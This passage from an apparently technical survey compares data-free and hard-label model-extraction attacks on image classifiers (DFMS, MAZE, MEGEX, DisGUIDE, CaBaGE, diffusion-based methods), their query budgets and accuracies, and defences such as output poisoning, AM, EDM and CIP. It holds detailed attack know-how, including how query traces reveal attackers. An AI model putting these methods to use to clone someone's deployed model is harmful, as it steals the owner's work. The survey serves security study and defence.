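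The generator's total loss is the adversarial loss plus the class-diversity loss times a coefficient, which is 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. At 500, the lopsided batch above raises the total loss by about 230 compared with a balanced batch, far more than a lower adversarial loss could offset. Averages of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 raise it by only 0.05. The class-diversity loss therefore works almost like a fixed rule, so the generator must balance the classes before resemblance to the proxy images counts for much.

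The exact coefficient hardly affects the clone's accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues tried six values from 100 to 1,000, using photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxy images, and accuracy stayed between 69.13% and 69.66%.

### Why balance matters more with class names

A soft label gives information about every class, including those the generator neglects, while a hard label gives positive evidence for only one class. The next table shows how strongly a single training example pushes each of the clone's scores up or down. This push equals the label's value minus the clone's probability for that class.

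| Class | Victim's probability | Clone's probability | Push from the soft label | Push from the hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.665 | 0.80 | −0.135 | +0.20 |
| Dog | 0.245 | 0.10 | +0.145 | −0.10 |
| Truck | 0.090 | 0.10 | −0.010 | −0.10 |

The clone underrates the picture's resemblance to a dog. The soft label corrects this, while the hard label pushes the dog score down further.

If the generator never makes an image that the victim labels "deer", every query with hard labels lowers the clone's score for deer, and the clone may end up never predicting that class. That alone would lower its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 percentage points. With soft labels, the clone can still learn something about deer from images of other things.

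Without a class-diversity loss, generators produce few images of some classes. After the first stage, very few of the generator's images fell into CIFAR-10's classes 1, 4 and 6 (cars, deer and frogs in the usual numbering from zero). With the loss, the images were spread almost evenly over all ten classes.

### What the proxy images are

Sanyal and colleagues used three kinds of proxy images:

- **Related photographs.** To attack a CIFAR-100 victim, they used CIFAR-10.
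- **Unrelated photographs.** To attack a CIFAR-10 victim, they used 40 CIFAR-100 classes that show things such as furniture, flowers, trees and food containers but no animals or vehicles. A smaller set had ten of these classes, among them plates, castles and keyboards. They also tried the house numbers of SVHN and the celebrity faces of CelebA.
- **Drawn shapes.** A program places 50 random triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a background of one colour, blurs the picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. They made 50,000 such pictures, half with large shapes and half with small ones, and used them in grey.

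In DFMS, "data-free" means only that the attacker has none of the victim's training data. An attacker who uses photographs still has to collect them, and sends some to the victim in the second step. Sanyal and colleagues call the version with drawn shapes "completely data-free" because the attacker doesn't have to collect any images. Rosenthal and colleagues reserve that description for DisGUIDE, which uses no proxy images of any kind.

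The attacker's choice of which shapes to draw affects the clone's accuracy. A clone of a ResNet-18 victim reached 80.34% with large shapes alone, 56.30% with small shapes alone, and 85.92% with both. An attacker without test images couldn't make this comparison, but could still check how evenly the victim's answers are spread over the classes. Grey pictures gave a more even spread than coloured ones, although the final clones differed by only about one percentage point.

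DFMS also assumes that the attacker knows the number of classes, which a single class name doesn't reveal but a list of probabilities would. This assumption is probably harmless, because *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a later hard-label attack, adds a class to the clone whenever the victim returns a new one.

### Counting the queries

The number of queries follows from the stages:

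total queries = 2 · n + E · P

Here n is the number of queries used for each of the two starting clones, E is the number of epochs in the alternating stage, and P is the number of proxy images, which is also the number of images generated per epoch. With 50,000 drawn pictures and 150 epochs, the total is 2 × 50,000 + 150 × 50,000 = 7.6 million queries.

Sanyal and colleagues limit the alternating stage to 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100. The queries for the starting clones bring the CIFAR-10 maximum to 8.1 million.

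The DFMS paper plots accuracy against the number of queries for an AlexNet victim, with drawn shapes as proxy images. It reports that the attack already performs well at 1.26 million queries and stops improving before 8 million, but doesn't give the accuracies along the curve. A test of the class-diversity coefficient also suggests that the later queries add little. That test used only 5,000 proxy photographs for 500 epochs, which comes to about 2.5 million queries by the formula. Its best clone reached 69.66%, against 70.57% in the main experiment, which used the same proxy images and a limit of 8 million queries.

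Clone accuracy was low in two experiments with budgets far below a million queries. Pei and colleagues designed their hard-label attack to save queries, and its CIFAR-10 clone reached 43.86% accuracy after 30,000. In the CaBaGE experiments, Rosenthal and colleagues allowed 250,000 queries against a ResNet-34 victim with 93.85% accuracy, and the clone reached 26.03%. Neither attack uses proxy images.

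Sanyal and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on victims that deliberately return some wrong class names. If an attacker needs q queries when every answer is right, then

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q / δ)

queries are enough when each answer is wrong with a probability of at most ρ, provided that ρ is below one half. The number δ sets the attacker's chance of failure. The first factor is 12.5 for ρ = 0.1 and 200 for ρ = 0.4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that model extraction is inevitable. The formula is little help in judging DFMS, however, because nobody knows q for a deep network. The version in the DFMS supplement also measures the clone's error as the distance between its parameters and the victim's, which has no meaning when the two networks have different architectures.

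### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test used a ResNet-34 victim with 95.59% accuracy and ResNet-18 clones.

| Proxy images | Class names only (DFMS-HL, 8 million queries) | Probabilities (DFMS-SL, 20 million queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% (0.88×) | 91.24% (0.95×) |
| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% (0.89×) | 90.88% (0.95×) |
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% (0.96×) | 93.96% (0.98×) |

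With drawn shapes and class names alone, DFMS came within 4 points of the 88.1% accuracy that DFME reached with 20 million queries and full probabilities. With the 40 classes of photographs, DFMS did better than DFME.

Photographs helped only when they were varied. Proxy images of house numbers (SVHN) gave 84.83% and celebrity faces 85.82%, hardly more than drawn shapes. The 40 CIFAR-100 classes hold 20,000 pictures, less than a third the size of the SVHN training set, but they show many kinds of object. KnockoffNets also did best with varied pictures.

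DFMS-SL saw the victim's probabilities and also used two and a half times as many queries as the hard-label attack, so the gap between the last two columns reflects both. Most of the gap probably comes from the probabilities, because the hard-label attack levels off before 8 million queries. The gap is 6.7 points with drawn shapes and 1.9 with the 40 classes, so an attacker with good proxy images loses little when the victim hides its probabilities.

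DFMS-SL trains its clone with DFME's ℓ1 loss on recovered logits. Switching to KL divergence lowered the clone's accuracy by only about 3 points, compared with more than 11 for DFME. DFME also uses the loss to train its generator, while in DFMS the loss directly affects only the clone. The smaller drop therefore fits the explanation by Truong and colleagues that KL divergence lowers accuracy mainly by giving the generator too weak a signal.

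The comparison with ZSDB3KD used drawn shapes and two other victims:

| Victim | Clone | ZSDB3KD | DFMS-HL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (about 80%) | AlexNet with half the filters | 59.46% | 67.03% |
| ResNet-18 (about 94%) | ResNet-18 | 50.18% | 85.92% |

Sanyal and colleagues report that DFMS used 500 times fewer queries. The accuracy gap is much wider for ResNet-18, which Wang did not test in this setting. The 50.18% presumably comes from Sanyal and colleagues' own run, with settings they chose, so the AlexNet comparison is safer.

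### What each part contributes

Sanyal and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, using the AlexNet victim and drawn shapes. Removing the class-diversity loss lowered the clone's accuracy by about 6 points. The clone's gradients reach the generator only through this loss, so 6 points is the best available estimate of how much those gradients help as a substitute for the victim's.

The discriminator contributed more. When the researchers stopped updating it, accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06%, and the generated images degenerated after a few epochs. In the full attack, the drawn shapes gradually merged into something like an object in front of a background. Sanyal and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator is picking up properties of the victim's training data. The evidence is weak, because they judged the images by eye and the discriminator keeps pushing the images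 to resemble the drawn shapes.

The clone's architecture made a large difference. The next table shows six clones of the same ResNet-18 victim, all made with the ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes.

| Clone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 84.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.37% |
| AlexNet | 79.37% |
| VGG-19 | 78.85% |
| VGG-11 | 74.59% |
| AlexNet with half the filters | 62.64% |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose a deeper network for the clone. Depth isn't the whole explanation, since the 19-layer VGG did slightly worse than the 8-layer AlexNet. The halved AlexNet came last by 12 points. All the experiments with AlexNet victims used it as the clone, so their results probably understate what the attack can do.

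### A hundred classes

The CIFAR-100 victim was a ResNet-18 with 78.52% accuracy, and the clone had the same architecture. With CIFAR-10 photographs as proxy images, the clone reached 72.83%, or 0.93× the victim's accuracy. With drawn shapes, it reached 43.56% (0.55×).

The gap between the two kinds of proxy image is 29 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the gap between drawn shapes and the 40 photograph classes was less than 8. Too few queries can't explain the larger gap, because 10 million queries average 100,000 per class. Drawn shapes probably don't contain the details that separate similar classes, such as maples and oaks, so the victim's outputs for coloured ellipses reveal little about how it distinguishes them. The class-diversity loss can't make up for that, because it relies on the clone, which hasn't learned to distinguish them.

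The good result depends on photographs related to the victim's own data, such as those in CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues report no test of the CIFAR-100 victim with unrelated photographs. The experiment shows that an attacker with suitable pictures can copy a 100-class classifier that returns only class names. An attacker with only images of drawn shapes gets a clone that misclassifies more than half of the test images.

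Later hard-label attacks did better without any pictures. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists two, DisGUIDE and QUDA, the second of which combines a weak image prior with reinforcement learning. Rosenthal and colleagues report in the CaBaGE paper that, with the same 10 million queries as DFMS, DisGUIDE reached 58.72% on CIFAR-100 and CaBaGE reached 64.45%. On CIFAR-10, with 8 million queries, DisGUIDE reached 87.93% and CaBaGE 89.28%. A better generator and training method can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost with drawn shapes, but both attacks still fell well short of the 72.83% that DFMS reached on CIFAR-100 with related photographs.

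## MAZE, MEGEX and DisGUIDE: what changes the number of queries

When an attack trains its own generator, its total number of queries is the number per round times the number of rounds the clone needs. DFME uses 29% of each round's queries to train the generator, and DFMS uses none. Several related attacks changed the queries per round or the number of rounds in other ways, and their results show which changes save the most queries.

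### MAZE: ten directions per image

MAZE, by Kariyappa and colleagues, has the same structure as DFME, including the forward-difference estimate of the victim's gradient. It measures disagreement by KL divergence instead of the ℓ1 distance between logits:

clone loss = KL( victim's probabilities ‖ clone's probabilities )

generator loss = − KL( victim's probabilities ‖ clone's probabilities )

MAZE estimates each gradient from ten random directions, where DFME uses one. A round has one generator step and five clone steps with 128 images each, so it costs

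128 × ( (10 + 1) + 5 ) = 2,048 queries

Only 640 of these, or 31%, train the clone. MAZE reuses them through experience replay. It stores the images that trained the clone along with the victim's outputs, and after each round's five new batches the clone trains on ten batches from the store. Replay needs no extra queries, and with it the clone trains on each output three times on average. It also keeps the clone from forgetting earlier images as the generator produces new ones.

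| Task | Victim | Queries | MAZE clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 91.0% | 5 million | 81.9% (0.90×) |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 5 million | 93.9% (0.99×) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.4% | 30 million | 88.3% (0.91×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 30 million | 89.9% (0.97×) |

On CIFAR-10, DFME also reached 89.9% with 30 million queries, but its normalised accuracy was 0.94× because its victim was more accurate. MAZE's CIFAR-10 victim was a small ResNet-20, and its clone was a 22-layer network with wider layers. On traffic signs, KnockoffNets used 50,000 borrowed pictures and did slightly better than MAZE.

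### The failed reproduction

Truong and colleagues tried to reimplement MAZE from its published description because Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code. With this reimplementation, their best CIFAR-10 clone reached 45.6% accuracy (0.48×) with 20 million queries, and their SVHN clone reached 91.1% (0.95×) with 2 million. The 45.6% in the DFMS paper's comparison comes from the same experiment.

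The two teams also disagree about the number of directions. Kariyappa and colleagues reported that the clone could not learn CIFAR-10 with very few directions, such as one. Truong and colleagues found that DFME needed half as many queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction as with ten.

The rerun used a more accurate victim and two thirds of the original budget, and without the code the team had to guess any setting that the paper leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues got weak results when they reran DFME, even though its code is public, which suggests that attacks of this kind are sensitive to such settings. The SVHN rerun did come close to the published result, although SVHN is an easy test.

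The loss probably explains part of the gap, since DFME also did worse with KL divergence. But that version of DFME still reached 76.7%, 31 points more than the MAZE rerun, so there must be another cause too. The number of directions probably isn't the cause, because DFME reached 85% with ten directions. Truong and colleagues note that the attacks also use different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. MAZE trains its generator with plain gradient descent, while DFME uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

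Neither figure is a reliable measure of MAZE's performance. Nobody else has confirmed the 0.97×, and the 0.48× is only what one competing team achieved without the code. DFME and later attacks show that data-free attacks can reach 0.9× on CIFAR-10, whether or not MAZE did. But a comparison that lists MAZE at 45.6% exaggerates how much newer attacks improve on it.

### MAZE-PD: a hundred real images

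Kariyappa and colleagues also tested MAZE-PD (for "partial data"), an extension for an attacker who has 100 random images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of it. MAZE-PD uses these images to train the generator to produce more realistic pictures.

It adds a fourth network, the critic, which gives every image a score. The critic learns to make the gap

average score of real images − average score of generated images

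as large as possible. A penalty keeps its scores from changing too steeply between similar images, since otherwise it could widen the gap just by multiplying all its scores. Under this restriction the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one collection of images would have to move to turn into the other. The generator then minimises

− KL( victim's probabilities ‖ clone's probabilities ) − 10 · critic's score

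If one image has a disagreement of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, and another has a disagreement of 0.3 and a score of 0.4, their losses are −2.5 and −4.3. Training therefore pushes the generator toward the second image, which looks more real, even though the victim and clone disagree less on it.

MAZE-PD reached 0.97× to 1.0× of the target's accuracy on all four tasks and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries than MAZE for the same accuracy. Each round still uses 2,048 queries, because the critic's ten training steps use none, so the saving comes entirely from needing fewer rounds. One likely reason is that the clone trains on images closer to those in the test set. Another is that the attacker owns the critic and can compute its gradient exactly, which gives the generator a reliable signal alongside the noisy gradient estimated from queries.

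The 100 images are useful only with a good method. With 100 images, the older JBDA attack reached 0.69× on FashionMNIST but only 0.13× to 0.27× on the other three tasks.

The 24-fold saving is measured against MAZE, an attack that Truong and colleagues could not reproduce, so the exact factor is less certain than the fact that there was a saving. The images also came from the victim's own training set, whereas a real attacker is more likely to have similar pictures from another source, which might help less.

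### MEGEX: a victim that explains its answers

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, showing which parts of the image mattered. The simplest kind, Vanilla Gradient, lists how fast the probability of each class changes with each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 numbers. These numbers are the victim's part of the gradient, which DFME and MAZE have to estimate. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) describes an attack that uses such an explanation, and cites Google Cloud as a service that offers gradient-based explanations.

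Suppose a victim with two classes outputs probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. The explanation shows that brightening one pixel raises the cat probability at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the dog probability at the same rate. The attacker needs the slopes of the logits. Dividing each rate by its probability gives 0.125 and −0.5, and subtracting their mean, −0.1875, gives slopes of 0.3125 for cat and −0.3125 for dog. These slopes are exact and require no second query.

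The MEGEX paper's formula for the ℓ1 loss gives −0.1875 for the cat logit in this example, which has the wrong sign. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the ℓ1 version of the attack did best.

MEGEX sends each generated image to the victim once, so a round uses six batches of queries, compared with seven for DFME and sixteen for MAZE. For the same number of rounds, MEGEX therefore needs 6/7 as many queries as DFME and 3/8 as many as MAZE.

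The exact gradient also cut the number of rounds, which saved far more than one seventh of the queries. Miura and colleagues ran MEGEX and DFME five times each on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy, using the ℓ1 loss for both. The table gives the average accuracy of the clones.

| Queries | MEGEX | DFME rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

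The rerun of DFME scored below the published 88.1%, but MEGEX beat both results with half the queries. This is compatible with DFME gaining little from extra directions, since a gradient estimate from ten directions in a 3,072-dimensional space is still mostly noise.

With KL divergence, both attacks ended at 72.1%, so the exact gradient didn't help. This supports the explanation that the KL gradient becomes too small to train the generator, even when the attacker knows it exactly. It also makes MAZE's published 89.9% with the same loss harder to explain, although MAZE used replay and different networks. On SVHN, MEGEX and DFME both reached 92.5%, because the task is easy for both.

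Miura and colleagues restarted any run whose clone was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. An attacker would have to pay for the abandoned queries, and would need test images to notice the failure. The attack also requires a service that returns plain gradients as explanations for every class. Other common explanations average the gradients over many versions of the image, and Miura and colleagues left those for future work.

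### DisGUIDE: two clones instead of an estimate

DisGUIDE, by Rosenthal and colleagues, trains two clones with the same architecture on the same images and the victim's answers to them. The clones start from different random parameters, so they make different mistakes. The generator looks for images on which the clones disagree. On such an image, at least one clone must differ from the victim, so training on the victim's answer will correct it. This method needs neither explanations nor gradient estimates.

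For each image and class, DisGUIDE takes the standard deviation of the two clones' probabilities, which for two numbers is half the gap between them:

| Class | First clone | Second clone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The disagreement on this image is 0.20. The generator's loss rewards high disagreement and adds the class-diversity loss from DFMS, with a weight of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100. The attacker can compute both parts from the clones alone, so every query is used to train the clones, and each answer trains both. A round uses 256 queries, against 1,792 for DFME, so the same query budget allows seven times as many generator updates. DisGUIDE also uses MAZE's replay, with three stored batches for every new one.

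DisGUIDE can't find images on which both clones make the same mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could get stuck if the clones agreed completely on wrong answers, but they never saw this happen.

DisGUIDE compares its results with the published results of DFME and DFMS at the same query budgets. The DFMS figures are from attacks that used drawn shapes as proxy images.

| Victim's task and answer | Queries | DFME | DFMS | DisGUIDE |
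|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 88.1% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | – | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100, soft labels | 10 million | – | – | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | – | 43.6% | 62.0% |

DisGUIDE's soft-label CIFAR-10 clone reached 0.98× the victim's accuracy. DisGUIDE trained the clone with cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the KL divergence that performed so badly in DFME. But in DisGUIDE, as in DFMS, this loss doesn't train the generator.

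DisGUIDE's accuracy is measured with its two clones voting together, which usually does better than a single network, so the comparison with DFMS favors it. Its hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varied by 1.7 points either way over five runs, about half its lead over DFMS. DFMS had reached 92.1% with varied photographs as proxy images, more than DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE's 18-point lead on CIFAR-100 is much too large for either voting or variation between runs to explain.

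Nguyen and colleagues noticed that DisGUIDE's victims had trained on images scaled to the generator's output range, which the DisGUIDE paper doesn't mention. When they reran the attack on their CIFAR-10 victim, which used a different scaling, the hard-label clone reached 81.8% accuracy with 10 million queries. Its accuracy varied widely during the run, from 51.4% at 7.4 million queries to 74.1% at 8.8 million.

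Their own attack, MetaDFME, aims to reduce these swings. It keeps a base generator and a temporary copy. In each round it updates the copy in two steps, towards images on which the clones disagree, and uses the copy to produce the queries. The base generator then moves part of the way towards the copy, so the images change less from round to round. Under the same conditions, MetaDFME reached about 75% after 2 million hard-label queries and 85.2% after 10 million.

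### Generators that already know what things look like

The attacks described so far, except DFMS, start with a generator that produces noise. Two recent papers instead use Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text descriptions, and report query budgets in the thousands.

Shi and colleagues prompted the model with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, trained a clone on the pictures, and then sent some of them to the victim for hard labels. Against a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10, the clone reached 80.6% before any queries, 81.5% with 5,000 and 87.9% with 200,000. The paper's text also gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but the 81.5% in its results table is the safer figure because it averages three runs.

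On CIFAR-100 the victim's answers mattered more, raising the clone's accuracy from 45.5% without queries to 60.5% after 150,000. The method requires the attacker to know what the classes mean, which the KnockoffNets threat model rules out. It also requires an image generator that can draw them, which is less likely to exist for classes such as defects in a factory's own products.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the images that Stable Diffusion can generate for those on which the victim is least certain, then queries the victim with slight variations of them. The table shows their results for DiMEx and DFME, measured as agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim.

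| Queries | DiMEx, soft labels | DiMEx, hard labels | DFME, soft labels | DFME, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58.3% | 41.5% | 33.5% | 25.1% |
| 10,000 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 70.4% | 62.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.5% | 83.1% | 87.8% | 85.2% |

The DFME columns are not believable. With its standard settings, DFME completes 56 rounds in 100,000 queries. Miura and colleagues got 33.6% from DFME with ten times as many soft-label queries, and Pei and colleagues got 12.35% with 250,000 hard-label queries. DiMEx also chooses its images by the spread of the victim's probabilities, which a hard label doesn't show, and the paper doesn't explain how the hard-label version works. Until another team repeats the experiment, DiMEx's figures are poor evidence that it needs fewer queries.

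### The lowest credible budgets

Rosenthal and colleagues counted the queries DisGUIDE needed to match the final accuracy of earlier attacks, averaging over five runs. In a later paper, they did the same for CaBaGE, which uses several generators instead of one, with DisGUIDE's accuracy as the target. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Answer | Clone's accuracy | Queries | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
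| Soft labels | 88.1% (0.92×) | 3.1 million | DisGUIDE |
| Soft labels | 91.2% (0.95×) | 7.0 million | DisGUIDE |
| Soft labels | 94.0% (0.98×) | about 16 million | CaBaGE |
| Hard labels | 84.5% (0.88×) | 4.0 million | DisGUIDE |
| Hard labels | 87.9% (0.92×) | 6.3 million | CaBaGE |

For an attacker with no pictures and no ready-made image generator, the lowest credible number of queries for a clone with about 0.9× the victim's accuracy is therefore 3.1 million with soft labels and 4.0 million with hard labels. Raising the soft-label clone from 0.92× to 0.98× took about five times as many queries.

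An attacker who knows the class names and can use Stable Diffusion needs far fewer queries. Shi and colleagues reached the same 87.9% with 200,000 hard-label queries as CaBaGE did with 6.3 million. For soft labels, only Thesia and Suthar report comparable figures.

The query counts for DisGUIDE and CaBaGE are somewhat optimistic because they mark the point where the clone matched an earlier result on the victim's test images, which an attacker doesn't have. The saving over DFME also looks larger than it is, because 20 million queries is DFME's whole budget, and DFME had already reached 85% after 10 million.

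## All three attacks on the same victims, with and without defences

The papers that introduced KnockoffNets, DFME and DFMS used different victims, clones and query budgets, so their results don't show which attack works best on a given classifier. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests all three on the same five victims, both without protection and with several defences. The same group later extended this conference paper into *D-ADD*, which changes some of the figures.

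### Five victims

| Victim's task | Classes | Architecture of victim and clone | Images KnockoffNets borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | Conv3 | 60,000 from FashionMNIST |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | Conv3 | 60,000 from MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WRN-16-4 | 50,000 from CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WRN-16-4 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| Flowers-17 | 17 | ResNet-18 | 15,620 from Indoor67 |

Conv3 is a small convolutional network, and WRN-16-4 is a 16-layer residual network with four times the usual number of filters. Flowers-17 has only 80 photographs of each kind of flower.

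KnockoffNets and DFME received a probability for every class, while DFMS received only class names. Mei and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and gave every clone that architecture, which makes theft easier and harder to defend against. They don't state each run's query budget, and say only in general that KnockoffNets needs 6 million queries and data-free attacks need 20 million.

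### Accuracy without a defence

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | KnockoffNets (soft labels) | DFME (soft labels) | DFMS (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.25% | 97.23% (0.98×) | 98.85% (1.00×) | 97.95% (0.99×) |
| FashionMNIST | 90.51% | 48.67% (0.54×) | 87.51% (0.97×) | 73.78% (0.82×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% | 87.11% (0.92×) | 91.12% (0.97×) | 89.01% (0.94×) |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% | 49.31% (0.66×) | 52.27% (0.70×) | 68.71% (0.92×) |
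| Flowers-17 | 88.75% | 82.35% (0.93×) | 64.12% (0.72×) | 67.05% (0.76×) |

DFME did best on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, DFMS on CIFAR-100, and KnockoffNets on flowers.

KnockoffNets made better copies when the borrowed images were more varied. Handwritten digits made a poor copy of the clothing classifier (48.67%, close to the 47.3% that Kariyappa and colleagues got with the same two collections), while clothing pictures made a good copy of the digit classifier. Similarly, CIFAR-100 images worked better against the CIFAR-10 victim than the reverse. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 cover a ten-class task well, but CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, which rarely get high scores from the CIFAR-100 victim for trees, furniture or people.

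On Flowers-17, KnockoffNets beat DFME by 18 points using 15,620 pictures of rooms. The victim scored 89% although the dataset has only 1,360 photographs, so it probably started from pretrained weights. If the KnockoffNets clone did too, it had an advantage. The generators had to learn to produce larger images than they were designed for. The test set can hold only a few hundred photographs, so gaps of a few points mean little here.

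The FashionMNIST ratios are uncertain because the conference paper and its longer version report different accuracies for the victim (86.08% and 90.51%) but identical accuracies for the undefended clones. If the victim's accuracy was 86.08%, DFME's clone was more accurate than the model it copied. Mei and colleagues probably retrained the victim and kept the old clone results.

### Which proxy images DFMS had

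Surprisingly, DFMS scored 16 points higher on CIFAR-100 than an attack that received every class probability, even though DFMS received only class names. This is probably because DFMS had photographs to learn from.

Neither version of the paper names the proxy images. In the original DFMS experiments, the CIFAR-100 clone reached 0.93× the victim's accuracy with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxy images and 0.55× with drawn shapes. The 0.92× here is consistent with photographs, and Mei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 for KnockoffNets against the same victim. However, they describe the data-free attacks as using only synthesized queries, which conflicts with this explanation because DFMS sends some of its proxy images to the victim early on.

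Other papers that ran DFMS on CIFAR-100 seem to differ in the same way. Wang, Shen and colleagues' *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023) reports 72.57% accuracy for a clone of an undefended victim when the attacker received only class names. *Model-Guardian* reports only 48.83%, even though its attacker received probabilities. The first figure is close to Sanyal and colleagues' result with photographs, and the second is closer to their result with shapes.

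DFME's figure for CIFAR-100 also varies between experiments. Nguyen and colleagues got 24.3% with 30 million queries, while Wang and colleagues got 58.72% with 200 million. Wang and colleagues' result fell to about 28% with clones of two other architectures. The 16-point gap between DFME and DFMS is therefore probably due more to the photographs and the query budget than to the algorithms.

### How the queries look to the owner

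The owner of a service sees the incoming images and knows which account sent them. Each attack leaves different traces in those images.

KnockoffNets sends ordinary photographs, any one of which could come from an honest customer. They stand out only because most are unrelated to the service's task, and even that signal can be weak, as Atli and colleagues found with their filter on Caltech256.

DFME sends patterns that resemble no object, and half of its generator queries are nearly identical copies of the other half. DFMS sends images that resemble its proxy images, so they look more natural.

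*Model-Guardian* measured this difference by training a detector on images from DFME and two ordinary image generators, together with real photographs. When the detector worked directly on the images, it recognised 97% of DFME's queries but only 61% of DFMS's, where guessing would give 50%. It was then given the gradient of a pretrained network's output with respect to each image's pixels. This mostly removes the content of the picture and keeps the small artefacts that generators leave when they enlarge a coarse grid into a full image. Detection rose to 98% for DFME and 94% for DFMS, with false alarms on 2% to 3% of real images.

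### Altering every answer

The simplest kind of defence changes the probabilities in every answer. A service might return 0.40 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.35 for truck instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A customer who wants the class name still gets "cat", but a clone trained on this answer learns that the picture looks almost as much like a truck as a cat.

Wang and colleagues tested two such methods, P-poison and GRAD, which choose the changes that most mislead a clone's training. They allowed a total change of up to 1.0 per answer. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods against KnockoffNets, which used 23,000 Caltech256 pictures to copy a bird classifier. The table shows the clones' accuracy.

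| Attack and victim | Labels | No defence | P-poison | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | Soft | 87.4% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-10 | Hard | 84.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| DFME, CIFAR-100 | Soft | 58.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-100 | Hard | 72.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| KnockoffNets, CUB200 | Soft | 55.5% | 24.9% | 24.3% |
| KnockoffNets, CUB200 | Hard | 31.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% |

Both defences weaken attacks that use the probabilities but have almost no effect on attacks that use only the class names, because they leave the top class unchanged. Changing it would give honest customers wrong answers.

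Newer methods of this kind face the same trade-off. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence that never changes the victim's top class. The defence lowered the share of CIFAR-10 images on which clone and victim agreed from 83% to 52%. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows the defence also knows that every top class is unaltered, and it offers optional settings that relax this guarantee slightly.

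### Misleading answers for unfamiliar images

A service can alter its answers much more strongly if it does so only for suspicious images. Mei and colleagues compared three defences that treat images unlike the training data differently:

- **AM** (adaptive misinformation) trains a detector of unfamiliar images together with the victim. A second network, trained to mislead, answers the images that the detector flags.
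- **EDM** (ensemble of diverse models) trains several models to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so an attacker gets inconsistent labels.
- **CIP** (categorical inference poisoning) uses a score called energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, and the blurred photograph's 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 give −1.20. High energy suggests an unfamiliar image. CIP trains the victim on examples of attack queries to widen the gap in energy between honest and malicious images.

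The table shows their effect on KnockoffNets clones.

| Victim | No defence | AM | EDM | CIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 32.8% |
| Flowers-17 | 82.4% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 12.9% |

All three defences worked well on flowers, where the attacker's pictures of rooms looked nothing like the training data. On CIFAR-10, every clone stayed above 68%. AM had no effect on CIFAR-100, probably because the attacker's pictures came from the same parent collection as the victim's. The AM figures have one decimal place where the rest of the published table has two, which suggests they come from another paper, so small differences between the columns mean little.

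These defences also depend on being trained on the right kind of unfamiliar image. In the *Model-Guardian* experiments on CIFAR-10, AM lowered the accuracy of DFME's clone from 88.1% to 82.0% and EDM lowered it to 83.7%, so both clones would still be useful to an attacker.

### Randomising the input

MeCo, the defence by Wang and colleagues, uses a small network to add a random disturbance to each image before it reaches the classifier. The disturbance depends on the image. The owner trains this network together with the victim so that the victim's answers hardly change on images like the training data. On unfamiliar images, the disturbance can change the probabilities and sometimes the predicted class.

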